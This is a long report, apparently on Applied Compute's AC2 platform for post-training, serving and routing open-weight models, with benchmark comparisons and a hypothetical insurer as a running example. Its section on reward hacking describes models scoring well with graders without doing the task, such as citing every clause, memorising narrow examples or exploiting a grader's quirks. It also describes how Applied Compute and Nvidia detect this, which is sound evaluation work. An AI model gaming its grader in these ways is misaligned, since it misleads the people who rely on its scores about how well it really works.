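| No training | 0% | 100% | 93.3% |
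| Imitating another model's answers | 67% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Imitating its own corrected answers | 84% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 48% | 65% | 92.5% |
| RMSD | 74% | 93.5% | 94.0% |

RMSD did clearly better than ordinary self-distillation and needed about half as many training steps to learn the behaviour. But the model learned the misspelling best by imitating its own answers after the researchers had edited that one word. Feng and Vaid consider this impractical because companies rarely have such examples. An insurer whose adjusters edit the model's draft letters would collect very similar examples, though, so it should try this simpler method before RMSD.

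*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that self-distillation can also do harm. In tests on five models that reason at length before answering, training with privileged information reduced accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms. RMSD changes fewer tokens, which might limit the damage, but a spelling test on a small model isn't enough to show whether it does.

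Applied Compute has also published research on learning from several teachers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses RL to train a specialist model for each field, then distils the specialists into one model. The insurer could train one specialist on flood damage and another on liability, then run only the combined model.

### Finding out what the model has learned

Researchers have to read the model's attempts to learn why its score is rising. In one of Harvey's tasks, the model had to write a memo about a proposed acquisition. Before training, GLM-5.1 loaded whole files into its conversation, wrote partly about the wrong deal and struggled to create the document. After training, it searched for specific phrases, used the tool provided for writing documents and made 42 tool calls instead of 104.

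According to Applied Compute, the model met 243 more criteria across the benchmark because it gave exact figures instead of rounding them, and 185 more because it reliably produced the document. It also invented fewer facts, although the grader had no specific penalty for inventing them.

Training doesn't always reduce an agent's token use. The model trained with Mercor's data took 43 steps per task, compared with 72 for its base model, but used four times as many tokens because it read more large files. Foody and colleagues also checked whether the model had lost other abilities and found no significant change on two general tests, which is reassuring but leaves many abilities untested.

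Applied Compute has automated part of this reading with an AI agent called Ari. In *Ari, Applied Compute's in-house AI research agent*, Sriram (2026) says it grew out of instructions for the programming agents Claude and Codex. Ari monitors training runs, starts dozens of sub-agents to read attempts in parallel, and keeps notes on each project for later runs.

In Sriram's example, Ari alerted a researcher to an error, and the researcher stopped the run. Ari found that too many simultaneous attempts had overloaded one of the systems generating them. It lowered the number of attempts, started a new run and monitored it to the end. This is useful, particularly for a self-service customer with no RL specialists. But Sriram doesn't report how often Ari is wrong, and a mistaken note in its memory could cause errors in later runs. The insurer would still need someone who could check its conclusions.

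### Reward hacking and the work with Nvidia

Reward hacking happens when a model gets a high score from the grader without doing the task properly. If the insurer's grader gives points for each policy clause that a letter mentions, the model may learn to mention every clause. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a long training run gives the model many chances to find a loophole by accident.

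Harvey's formula closes one such loophole by penalising useless citations. Researchers can find others by reading the model's attempts, and Applied Compute uses Ari to look for them. Sallade and Scharfstein warn that self-distillation can go wrong in a similar way. They saw a model improve at the desired behaviour within ten steps, then found that it had memorised a narrow set of examples.

Applied Compute also looks for reward hacking on behalf of Nvidia, which develops the Nemotron family of open-weight models. Before Nvidia includes a new capability in its main RL run, Applied Compute can train for it separately on its own systems. Applied Compute's *Post-Training Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) says the company then reports how much the model improved, which reward designs kept working and which the model hacked. Finding a bad grader this way costs a fraction of what it would in the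 full run.

A larger model or longer training may uncover loopholes that a small trial run missed. Applied Compute doesn't say how many hacks it has found or how many it failed to catch. The arrangement gives its researchers experience with a family of models that they also train for customers in software engineering, financial services and logistics. It also suggests that Nvidia, which has plenty of RL expertise of its own, finds their work useful.

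The best protection is a check that wasn't used in training. Harvey's benchmark is weak here because Applied Compute used GPT-5 Mini as the grader in training, to make large runs affordable, and again in the final tests. If the legal model had learned to exploit a quirk of GPT-5 Mini, its test score would have risen too. Having another model or, better still, lawyers grade a sample of the answers would show whether this had happened.

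At DoorDash, for example, human graders reviewed the model's work under realistic conditions after the automated scores had risen. The company then compared the old and new systems on a large sample of real menus, and human reviewers confirmed the improvement.

### Deployment and the next run

DoorDash went on to use the model for all its US menus. Applied Compute supplied it as a software library that fitted into DoorDash's existing code. Customers can also run a finished model on AC2, which uses the same software and numerical precision as in training so that small technical differences don't change the model's behaviour. Applied Compute promises in *Build your model factory* that self-service customers own their weights too, which partly answers the question its August announcement left open.

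Once the model is in use, adjusters' corrections to payments and letters show the insurer where it went wrong and provide material for further training. RL can't always use these corrections directly, because it needs several attempts at the same task and a policyholder reports a burst pipe only once. Self-distillation needs only the stored conversation and a hint about what the model should have done. Sallade and Scharfstein say their team usually starts with self-distillation, then moves on to fresh attempts where it can recreate the task.

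The model learns very little from a hint like "do better", but a note placed just before the mistake, telling it to check whether the house was empty, gives it something specific to learn. One way to test a hint is to give it to the model and let it try again. If the answer doesn't improve, training on the hint is unlikely to help.

Applied Compute also offers to update models continuously from live feedback and to try new versions on part of a customer's traffic first. If the insurer's model learned from policyholders' reactions, these updates could gradually make it too generous, because policyholders complain much more often about rejected claims than about overpayments. The insurer would need to run every new version through a fixed set of test claims.

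The whole procedure is becoming easier to copy. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, the company post-trained a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model using SkyRL, an open-source RL system, and released the full training script. A customer with engineers as capable as Mercor's can therefore do much of this without Applied Compute, though few of Palo Alto Networks' customers are likely to have such engineers.

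## How does it run the models and choose between them?

When training ends, the insurer has a set of files containing its model's weights. An inference service runs the model so that the claims agent can use it at any hour. The service first copies the weights from storage into its GPUs' memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, far more than one GPU can hold, so the service spreads it over several GPUs that work together on every token.

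*Intelligent Router for LLM Workloads* (Parayil, Mallick and colleagues) points out that the two phases of answering a request make different demands on computing power and memory. During prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chips can process thousands of tokens at once, so their calculating speed is usually the limit. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch weights from memory again for each token.

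Batching means working on many requests together so that they share each fetch of the model's weights. Suppose each fetch takes a hundredth of a second and produces one token per request. The chips then produce 100 tokens a second for a single request, and up to 5,000 a second for a batch of 50. A busy service can therefore charge much less per token than a quiet one.

Demand also varies. After a storm, the insurer may receive a week's claims in a day. The service can load the same weights onto more GPUs, creating copies called replicas, and shut the replicas down when claims fall. Idle replicas cost money, but if the service shuts down all of them, the next customer has to wait while it finds GPUs and loads the weights. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says this delay, known as a cold start, and the complexity of the set-up are the two main obstacles for companies that try to run open-weight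 models themselves.

### Why agents are expensive to serve

An agent calls the model again after each tool it uses, and each call includes everything that has happened so far. Twenty steps with a 15,000-token claims file therefore raised the insurer's bill from $60 a day to $1,200.

Most of that text is the same every time. As the model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and uses them again for every later token. The service can keep these numbers in memory, in a KV cache, and calculate them only for new text. If the supplier charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, each claim costs as much as 43,500 ordinary tokens instead of 300,000, and the daily bill falls to about $174.

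The cache uses GPU memory, though, which limits batch size. If a group of GPUs has 400 gigabytes free and each agent's context takes up 10 gigabytes, the group can serve only 40 agents at once, however fast its chips are. The cache is also stored on particular machines. Finn explains in *Routing requests you haven't seen yet* that the service may send a request to a machine that already holds the cached text, send it to the least busy machine, or try to balance the two.

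Even keeping track of the caches takes work. Prompts from agents are long and largely repeated, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact*, and clearing out expired records more efficiently raised the output of one test system by 13.7%. The models behind coding agents can have trillions of weights, and *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) argues that a service has to run its chips close to their maximum speed to handle them. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents with long contexts. A shortage would raise the price of the strongest models and give companies more reason to use smaller ones where they can.

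### Shared and dedicated capacity

A customer can share GPUs with others and pay per token, or reserve some and pay for the time. If the insurer reserves eight GPUs at the $2 an hour each assumed earlier, it pays $384 a day whether or not any claims arrive. A shared service at $2 per million tokens would cost more than that only if the insurer used over 192 million full-price tokens a day. Its simple claims model uses only 30 million. The agent would cost more than $384 a day on the shared service without caching, but caching could reduce that to $174.

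Besides price, the choice depends on the workload and the type of training. Modular, which sells both kinds of service, recommends shared capacity for variable traffic and dedicated capacity where response times have to be consistent. CoreWeave's *Inference built for real-world demand* describes a shared service that offers a selection of open-weight models and supports LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Customers with fully custom weights have to use dedicated GPUs. Full-parameter training could therefore commit the insurer to a more expensive way of running its model.

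### Applied Compute's inference service

Applied Compute built AC2's inference service around dedicated capacity. The service adds and removes replicas as traffic changes, and the company promises 99.9% uptime, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. AC2 uses speculative decoding to generate text faster. A fast method, often a small model, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three of four guesses, the chips fetch its weights once instead of at least three times.

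Applied Compute says a customer can put any saved checkpoint from a training run into use within minutes. The new version takes over at the same network address, so the insurer doesn't have to change the claims system that calls it or the rules on who may use it.

By November 2026, Applied Compute also offered a choice between "serverless" inference, where the customer doesn't manage any machines, and a virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of a public cloud. An insurer that needs to keep medical records inside its own environment may therefore no longer need an embedded project to do so.

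About twelve weeks after AC2's launch, Applied Compute said it was processing more than a trillion tokens a day. This is a lot for such a new service, but four customers the size of the technology group Prosus, which processes 8.2 trillion tokens a month (Prosus, 2026), could account for it. Fireworks, an established rival, says it handles 25 trillion a day, according to Activant Capital.

The figure of a trillion tokens a day also looks less impressive next to Applied Compute's revenue. A run rate of $100 million is about $274,000 a day, so even if all of it came from inference, the company would bring in only 27 cents per million tokens. Most of the tokens may be cached text or come from small, cheap models, or the total may include tokens that models generate during training, any of which would make the token count a poor guide to income.

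### Using records of use for training

AC2 runs a finished model with the same software that trained it. Different programs might round numbers differently, which can change a token, and one changed token can change the rest of a long answer.

Doing both jobs on one system also makes it easier to train on adjusters' corrections, because AC2 can store each correction with the prompt, tool calls and answer it refers to. Rivals are taking a similar approach. Together AI's *The production platform for open-weight AI inference* (2026) announced a closed trial of custom training, including RL, in July.

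The insurer has to allow this. Applied Compute says customers decide what to use for training and what to retain, and can opt out of training at any time. "Opt out" could mean that records are collected by default, so the insurer should check its contract. It would also need a legal basis for training on policyholders' letters and medical details. Opting out later stops new training but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. If a policyholder asked the insurer to delete a record, the insurer might have to go back to an older checkpoint or retrain the model.

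### How the router chooses a model

A customer may also want to use several models. Applied Compute's website shows a router that chooses among three: OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra, a custom version of the open-weight GLM-5.3, and Nvidia's small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Requests to Astra have to leave the insurer's environment, so the insurer would need a rule that keeps medical files away from Astra, whatever the router predicts.

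*Training an Agentic Router for Optimal Cost-Performance on SWE Tasks* (Becker and Garg, 2026) is Applied Compute's most detailed account of how it builds routers. The article, published in June, doesn't mention the company's router, Shift-1, which may work differently.

Becker and Garg trained a small open-weight model, the router, to assign programming tasks to Nemotron 3 Ultra, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The 497 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bugs in open-source software. Each of the three models tried each task three times. The model with the best results counted as the right choice for that task, with ties going to the cheapest. The router was trained by reinforcement learning, earning one point for the right choice and nothing for a wrong one.

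The router predicts which model will do best for the money, without trying to fix the bug itself. It receives the bug report, information about the code and a summary of what each model does well. A version that can search the code before choosing did better than one that relied on a fixed summary of the code.

The router defaults to Nemotron, the cheapest model, for narrow, clearly described bugs. Its instructions favour Opus when a fix depends on Python's finer rules, or when a complaint about inconsistency concerns something that appears in more than two files. Becker and Garg found that the length of the bug report was a poor guide. The same may be true of insurance, where a long claim can be simple and a one-page claim can involve two policies that each exclude the other's risk.

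When the researchers gave the router half a point for choosing a model that tied for best but cost more, it learned to send everything to Opus, because Opus was so often among the tied models.

| Policy | Tasks passed | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always Nemotron 3 Ultra | 71.0% | $0.39 |
| Always GPT-5.5 | 77.6% | $1.17 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.4% | $1.17 |
| Trained router | 76% | $0.88 |
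| Best model for every task, chosen afterwards | 89.0% | Less than either closed model |

Becker and Garg give only a rough cost for the closed models, about three times Nemotron's. The router came close to GPT-5.5's pass rate for about 25% less money, but it passed clearly fewer tasks than Opus. It chose between models better than any of the three large models did when the researchers gave them the same job.

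Sending a random 63% of tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron would also cost about $0.88 per task and would pass about 79% of them, which makes the router's result look weaker. The comparison isn't exact, because the router was scored only on tasks the researchers had kept out of training, while the single-model scores cover all 497. Still, the published figures don't show that this router did better than random assignment.

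The 89% ceiling is probably too high as well, because each model has only three attempts and some do best by luck. If all three models had a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, picking whichever happened to do best would give an apparent pass rate of about 73%.

### The 55% saving

The main claim for routing on AC2 is that a router trained there cut the cost of using OpenAI's Astra by 55% without a noticeable loss of quality. It isn't clear whether this router is Shift-1. Neither Becker and Garg's article nor Applied Compute's website gives a test of the claim for Astra. Becker and Garg measured quality by whether the repaired code passed its tests, but they used older models and saved far less.

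The size of the saving depends on how much work the router moves and how cheap the other model is:

saving = share of work moved × (1 − cheaper model's cost ÷ Astra's cost)

If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much as Astra, saving 55% requires moving work that would have made up about 61% of the customer's Astra spending (0.55 ÷ 0.9). If the easy requests are also short, the router has to move more than 61% of requests. If the cheaper model costs a third as much, as Nemotron did in Becker and Garg's tests, the share of spending rises to about 83%. If it costs half as much, moving everything would save only 50%.

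Mistakes further raise the share of work that the router has to move. If Astra has to redo a tenth of the moved work, the customer pays for that part twice. The router then has to move about 69% of the work to save 55%, even when the cheaper model costs a tenth as much as Astra.

Other reported savings suggest that 55% is possible. Clay's head of AI says on Applied Compute's website that a router on AC2 cut the cost of running Claygent, Clay's research agent, by up to 47% while maintaining quality. Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment* describes a customer of the software company LiteLLM that saved $12,249 over more than 270,000 requests. Nvidia claims 74% for its free router, Switchyard, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. But Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026)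 puts companies' reported savings at up to 30% in some cases. These figures depend so heavily on each company's mix of work that the insurer can't assume it would save as much as Clay.

The savings from routing can also shrink. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported in August that token prices had fallen sharply since May as the developers of closed models tried to win back customers. Suppose the insurer would spend $100 on Astra without the router, and the router saves it $55. If Astra's price halves and the cheaper model's price stays the same, the router saves about $24.

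### Hard requests

An average score can hide serious mistakes. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims are hard, and the router wrongly sends 20 of them to a cheap model, which gets half wrong. Those ten mistakes are only 0.5% of the day's claims. A test of 500 tasks would probably miss a drop that small, because chance alone typically moves an 80% pass rate by nearly two percentage points. "No noticeable loss" therefore means little unless the hard cases are scored separately.

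Some published tests do find a loss. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, released a router in October 2026 that rates each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own test, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but had a success rate ten points lower. The lower price might justify the extra failures when drafting letters, but not when approving payments.

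Simple routing rules do worse. *Beyond a Single Model* (2026), from the open-source project vLLM, describes an early router that sorted requests by subject, which proved too crude for real traffic. *Open-weight routing at scale*, from the software company TrueFoundry, reports a test in which a fixed 80/20 split of requests between two models, regardless of difficulty, gave lower quality than using either model alone. Sorting requests by difficulty gave better quality than the cheaper model but cost about five times as much per token.

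Agents make it harder to choose a model. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing routers were designed for chat, and presents one for agents that call tools. InfoQ reports doubts about whether a router can keep track of the stakes over a long session. For example, an adjuster's message saying "yes, go ahead" looks trivial on its own, even if it approves a $200,000 payment.

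NVIDIA suggests that a router could choose again at each step, using a small model for routine follow-up and a large one for reasoning. But one model can't normally use another's cache. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much as Astra, and Astra's cached text is 90% off, switching to the cheaper model for one step saves nothing on reading a long conversation. Speakers on a panel summarised by AI Engineer (2026) said that cheap tokens can add up to an expensive task, and suggested switching models between phases of a job, such as exploring a problem and checking the solution.

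Another approach is to start with a cheap model and switch to another when it performs poorly, as the coding company Factory does. This works only if the software can detect a failure. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a banking test that used instructions adapted to each model and, in one set-up, a larger model for difficult situations. The method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, and the reported cost excludes developers' time.

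An insurer that has already built a grader for training could use it for this too, which is a good reason to buy both services from one supplier. Becker and Garg also propose training the cheaper model on the tasks it fails, so that the router can send it more work. The insurer would have to retrain and retest the router each time, because the old router would still send other models the tasks that the cheaper model had learned to do.

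## Do models trained this way beat the best closed models?

Models trained this way sometimes beat the best closed models on narrow tasks, and more often they come close for much less money. Applied Compute's chief executive, Yash Patil, goes further in Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026): "Frontier models set the floor, specialized models and custom post-training raise the ceiling." Frontier models are the most capable general models, and most of them are closed. If Patil is right, an insurer that trains an open-weight model on its own claims should get better decisions than any closed model could give it, probably for less money.

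Applied Compute has published detailed results for four customers: DoorDash, Cognition, Mercor and Harvey. In each case the measurements come from Applied Compute, the customer or both.

### DoorDash and Cognition

DoorDash already had an AI system that turned photographs and PDFs of menus into online listings, and it trained a model with Applied Compute to correct that system's mistakes. In DoorDash's trial on real menus, the share of low-quality listings fell by about 30%, according to Applied Compute, which would reduce a 10% share to about 7%. Human reviewers graded both versions, which makes this the most realistic of the four tests. But the trial compared the new model only with DoorDash's existing system, so a closed model might have done just as well. Applied Compute doesn't name the base model or give a cost.

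Before training its bug finder, Cognition tried the available open and closed models. Applied Compute says that only Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough, but that it was too slow and expensive. The two companies instead trained an open-weight model, which they don't name, and compared it with Opus on two tests. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

The first test used examples held back from the same collection as the training data. Feng and colleagues report that the open-weight model started 0.09 behind Opus and caught up. The second test used bugs that Cognition had found in its own code. Training reduced the gap on that test from 0.49 to 0.29, which is still large.

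An insurer could easily get the same two results. Its model might match Opus on old claims held back from training but fall well behind when the company starts selling a new kind of policy, and testing only on old claims wouldn't reveal that gap.

Cognition released the model anyway, because it finds bugs about ten times as fast as Opus. Some of that speed probably comes from the specialised Cerebras chips it runs on. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the most capable model for the job. But many programmers abandon this kind of check after ten seconds, so a fast model that misses some bugs may be more useful than a slow one that finds them.

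### Mercor's professional tasks

Mercor's test, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, and two main measures of performance. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines the mean score as the average share of criteria that a model meets, and Pass@1 as the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion on the first attempt.

*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes the first training run. Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6 on 874 of Mercor's tasks. This nearly doubled the model's Pass@1 from 3.8%, but it still failed more than nine tasks in ten.

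A month later, in February 2026, Applied Compute trained a newer base model, GLM-4.7, on nearly 2,000 tasks. This time the trained model beat the best closed models in one of the three professions, corporate law, where it passed 26.6% of the tasks, more than any other model on Mercor's leaderboard. Across all three professions it came fourth by mean score, whereas the untrained GLM-4.7 was 17th.

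It was also much cheaper to run. Foody and colleagues list input prices per million tokens of as little as $0.50 for GLM-4.7 and $10 for Opus 4.6 on long tasks. The trained model used about two million tokens per task. If nearly all of them were input, a task cost about $1, compared with $20 for Opus to read the same amount.

Mercor sells training data, so it benefits from showing that its data works. It kept the test tasks, and the imaginary companies they are set in, out of the training set, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But Mercor's experts wrote the training and test tasks in the same format, which gives the trained model an advantage. The choice of harness probably put the trained model at a disadvantage, because Mercor ran it in a simpler harness and ran the untrained models in a richer one that often improves results.

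The large Qwen model that Mercor trained in September without Applied Compute improved by a similar amount, with its Pass@1 rising from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the gain carried over when Mercor switched to a very different harness, and the model also improved on a separate test of computer work. This is good evidence that training on expert tasks works.

Mercor had already raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% just by fixing broken tools and other faults in the harness. It would have expected about the same gain from one pass through the training data.

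### Harvey's legal agent and document tables

Applied Compute tested the legal agent it trained from GLM-5.1 on 180 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the share of criteria the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, ahead of both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, or about 23 of the 180, but Opus still scored higher on this stricter measure.

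All the models ran in the same harness at their highest reasoning setting, so this is a fairer comparison than most. The two companies don't give a cost per task. Which measure matters more depends on how a law firm would use the agent. A memo that meets 55 of 60 criteria could save time for a lawyer who would check it anyway, but an agent that works unsupervised has to get everything right.

Applied Compute reports that scores improved most on antitrust tasks and fell slightly in the few areas of law with the fewest training tasks. An insurer that trains a model on thousands of burst-pipe claims but only forty subsidence claims should therefore test it separately on subsidence.

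The document model that Applied Compute and Harvey trained from GLM-5.2 is the best support for Patil's claim. It fills in tables with answers from as many as 10,000 documents at a time. Harvey says the model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per answer.

The task suits training well because the answers are short and the format is fixed. The training formula also rewarded the precise citations that Harvey wanted, so some of the 12-point lead probably reflects Harvey's preferences more than greater legal ability. This helps Harvey, whose customers have to use those citations. Another company with different preferences might see a smaller lead.

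### Harvey Tenet and other companies' results

In August 2026, Harvey announced Tenet, its first in-house model, which it trained with Applied Compute's rival Fireworks. Tenet started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files for the training and ended up with about 1,750 practice tasks.

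Tenet fully passed 19.7% of held-out LAB tasks, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3 before post-training, according to Fireworks AI's *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work*. The cost per task rose only slightly, from $5.62 to $5.92. Harvey ranked Tenet second among the models it compared on LAB. Tenet came first on a separate set of contract tasks, though training raised the score less there, from 9.3% to 11.3%.

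Harvey also tested Tenet on benchmarks that weren't used in its training. On the corporate law tasks in APEX-Agents, Tenet scored 74.0% in Harvey's own harness, 6.5 points more than the 67.5% that Kimi K3 scored there without Harvey's training. Mercor's published score for Kimi K3 is 58.8%, so more than half of the roughly 15-point gap between that score and Tenet's came from the harness. On Redline Bench, a test of contract negotiation that Harvey ran in the standard harness, training added 6.2 points.

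Tenet didn't lose much general legal knowledge, judging by its results on several older tests. Harvey and Fireworks trained it with the cheaper LoRA method, so a company may not need Applied Compute's full-parameter training even for work this difficult.

A small model can do well on a narrower task. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence* describes how the coding company Factory trained two LoRA adapters to find passwords and other secrets left in code. With false alarms limited to 5%, the adapters caught about 70% of the real secrets, while GPT-5.5 caught about 59% and was slower and less cost-effective.

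Some companies could get much of the saving without training a model. Fireworks AI's *Matching frontier performance through training and harness engineering* describes another project with Harvey, in which GLM 5.1, with no extra training, did the work and called Claude Opus 4.7 for advice when needed. This combination fully passed 18 of 100 legal tasks for $368, while Opus alone passed 14 for $954. The difference of four tasks could be chance, but the combination cost over 60% less.

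Training can also fail. In *GRPO Didn't Pass the Bar (But the Harness Did)*, two Stanford students, Nguyen and Reilly, tried to improve a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's performance on LAB. A specialised harness helped, but reinforcement learning didn't, perhaps partly because the model was much smaller than GLM-5.1.

Suppliers rarely publish failures like this. If a supplier completed twenty projects and only five of the models beat the best closed one, it could publish those five and appear to succeed every time. Applied Compute's case studies show that its method can work, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how likely it is to work on claims.

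### The same test, different scores

Kimi K3 scored 10.8% on LAB in Harvey's comparison, and Tenet scored 19.7%. According to Kimi, the same model scored 26.7% in a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That version used a different harness and different grading. Harvey took Kimi K3's score from another testing firm, Vals AI, but ran Tenet itself and gave it one extra tool, so even Harvey's before-and-after comparison isn't exact.

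Both firms released new versions of the test in the autumn. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) averages the verdicts of two AI graders. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three, and gives no credit for a task if the model invented something that would mislead a reader on an important point. These are the results for five models that appear in both:

| Model | Vals AI: tasks fully passed | Artificial Analysis: tasks fully passed | Artificial Analysis: serious inventions per task |
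|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Meta's two Muse models are well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one version and behind it in the other, probably in large part because they make up much more. An insurer that graded its claims model only against a list of required points could similarly choose a model that covers every point but makes up a clause.

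The table also shows that the best closed model is hard to identify. In Vals AI's test, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $19.37 per task, more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, but passes less than a third as many tasks. A custom model that beats one closed model may still lose to another, so the insurer should compare its model with several.

Tenet isn't on Vals AI's list, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1% at $10.55 per task. Kimi K3 scores 12.9% there, about two points more than in the comparison with Tenet. If training added as much here as it did in that comparison, Tenet would score between 22% and 24%. With only 120 tasks, chance can easily move a score by four points, so Tenet might be roughly level with the leader for little more than half the price.

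But Meta's Muse Ember scores 25.0% for 12 cents per task, about a fiftieth of what Tenet cost. If Ember makes up as much false information as Meta's larger models, a law firm may spend the savings checking Ember's output. Even so, a general model this cheap makes custom training much harder to justify on price.

The highest score in Artificial Analysis' version, 20.8%, belongs to a specialised closed product. OpenAI launched Astra for Law in September, combining its general model with an index of American case law, statutes and regulations, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026). A developer can spread the cost of such a product over an entire profession. If OpenAI built a similar product for insurance, it would cover the law better than most custom models, but it would still lack information on how any one insurer treats an empty house.

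### How long an advantage lasts

Harvey has already lost one advantage over general models. It had worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on case law, as OpenAI's *Harvey* describes. In August 2024, *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) reported that Harvey's proprietary models did significantly better than publicly available ones on Harvey's own legal test. In less than a year, according to Harvey, seven general models running inside its product had overtaken the system it first tested. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the leading general models had improved from about 60% to 90% on the same test by February 2026.

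Applied Compute lost its lead on APEX-Agents even faster. Its model led the corporate law ranking in February with 26.6%. Kimi K3, released five months later, scored more than twice as much without any of Harvey's training. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached 82.4% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor. That score covers more than corporate law, and Mercor may have changed the test since February, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

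Applied Compute's answer, according to its website, is a "model factory", in which a customer keeps its harness and data pipeline and repeats the training on each stronger base model. The results so far support this. Training on Mercor's tasks improved GLM 4.6, GLM-4.7 and two Qwen models, and Harvey's training still helped Kimi K3, which started from a much higher level. The insurer's graders and corrected claims could therefore stay useful long after its first model is out of date.

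Each repetition costs money, however. Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months to train Tenet. At an assumed $4 an hour for each chip, that comes to roughly $860,000, not counting pay for lawyers or researchers. If the insurer's agent, with caching, uses the equivalent of 87 million full-price tokens a day, a closed model would cost about $318,000 a year at the $10 per million that Foody and colleagues' figures imply for Opus 4.6. A custom model at $0.50 per million would save about $300,000 of that, so a training run as large as Tenet's would take almost three years to pay for itself. The insurer would want to replace the model long before then, so it would need a much smaller run or many more claims to recover the cost in time.

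The training tasks also become less useful as base models improve, because a model that already settles 95% of the old claims correctly has little left to learn from them. The adjusters would then have to find harder claims. Harvey had to do something similar when general models reached 90% on its first test.

Applied Compute also depends on other companies to keep releasing strong open-weight models on acceptable terms. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot, The Next Web reports. This requirement could cover Applied Compute.

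Repeated training makes the most sense when a company does the same narrow task a huge number of times. One of Harvey's tables can need answers from 10,000 documents, so cutting the cost of each answer by 90% could soon pay for another training run. An insurer with 2,000 claims a day has far fewer answers to spread the cost of training over. Unless its rules are unusually complicated, it might do better to improve its harness and wait for a cheaper general model.

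## Will companies run a mix of open and closed models?

Many large companies will probably run a mix of open and closed models, and the heaviest users of AI already do. It is less certain how much they will spend on open-weight models, where Palo Alto Networks hopes to earn back its $4.5 billion.

Arora told analysts on 18 November that every large company has decades of records, internal playbooks and institutional judgment that it can't expose to public models (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). He argued that an open-weight model avoids this problem because the company can adapt it to those records and decide where it runs. He still expects closed models to do some of the work, so "every enterprise is going to run a mix of open and closed models", as Dina quotes him.

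Finally, Palo Alto Networks claims that no large provider offers open-weight models securely today. Arora told analysts that a chief executive who had met Applied Compute that morning had just sent him an enthusiastic text. Arora said that the executive's company would have worried about entrusting a large application to a team of 100 people, and that Palo Alto Networks' backing removed that worry.

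The claim about providers depends heavily on the word "securely". Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent out open-weight models on their clouds. Databricks, whose data software thousands of companies use, hosts GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and other open-weight models, and in November it published its own case for mixing them with closed ones. Together AI's chief executive makes much the same argument about cost, control and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). Palo Alto Networks would mainly add supervision of the models, so its claim depends on how well that product works.

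### The 60% figure

To support his argument, Arora said open-weight models had grown from under 5% of token traffic to more than 60% in a year. He didn't say whose traffic he meant.

Nobody can count all the world's tokens, partly because companies that run models on their own machines don't have to report their usage. Most public figures come from gateways, services that pass requests from customers' software to models from many developers.

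The closest match to Arora's figure comes from the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Closed models led there in late October 2025, when Claude Haiku 4.5 alone handled 24% of the tokens, according to Aigazine's *Anthropic's Claude models dominate AI usage* (2025). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts the open-weight share at 11% in April 2026 and 29% in June. The share reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that it had passed 70% for the first time.

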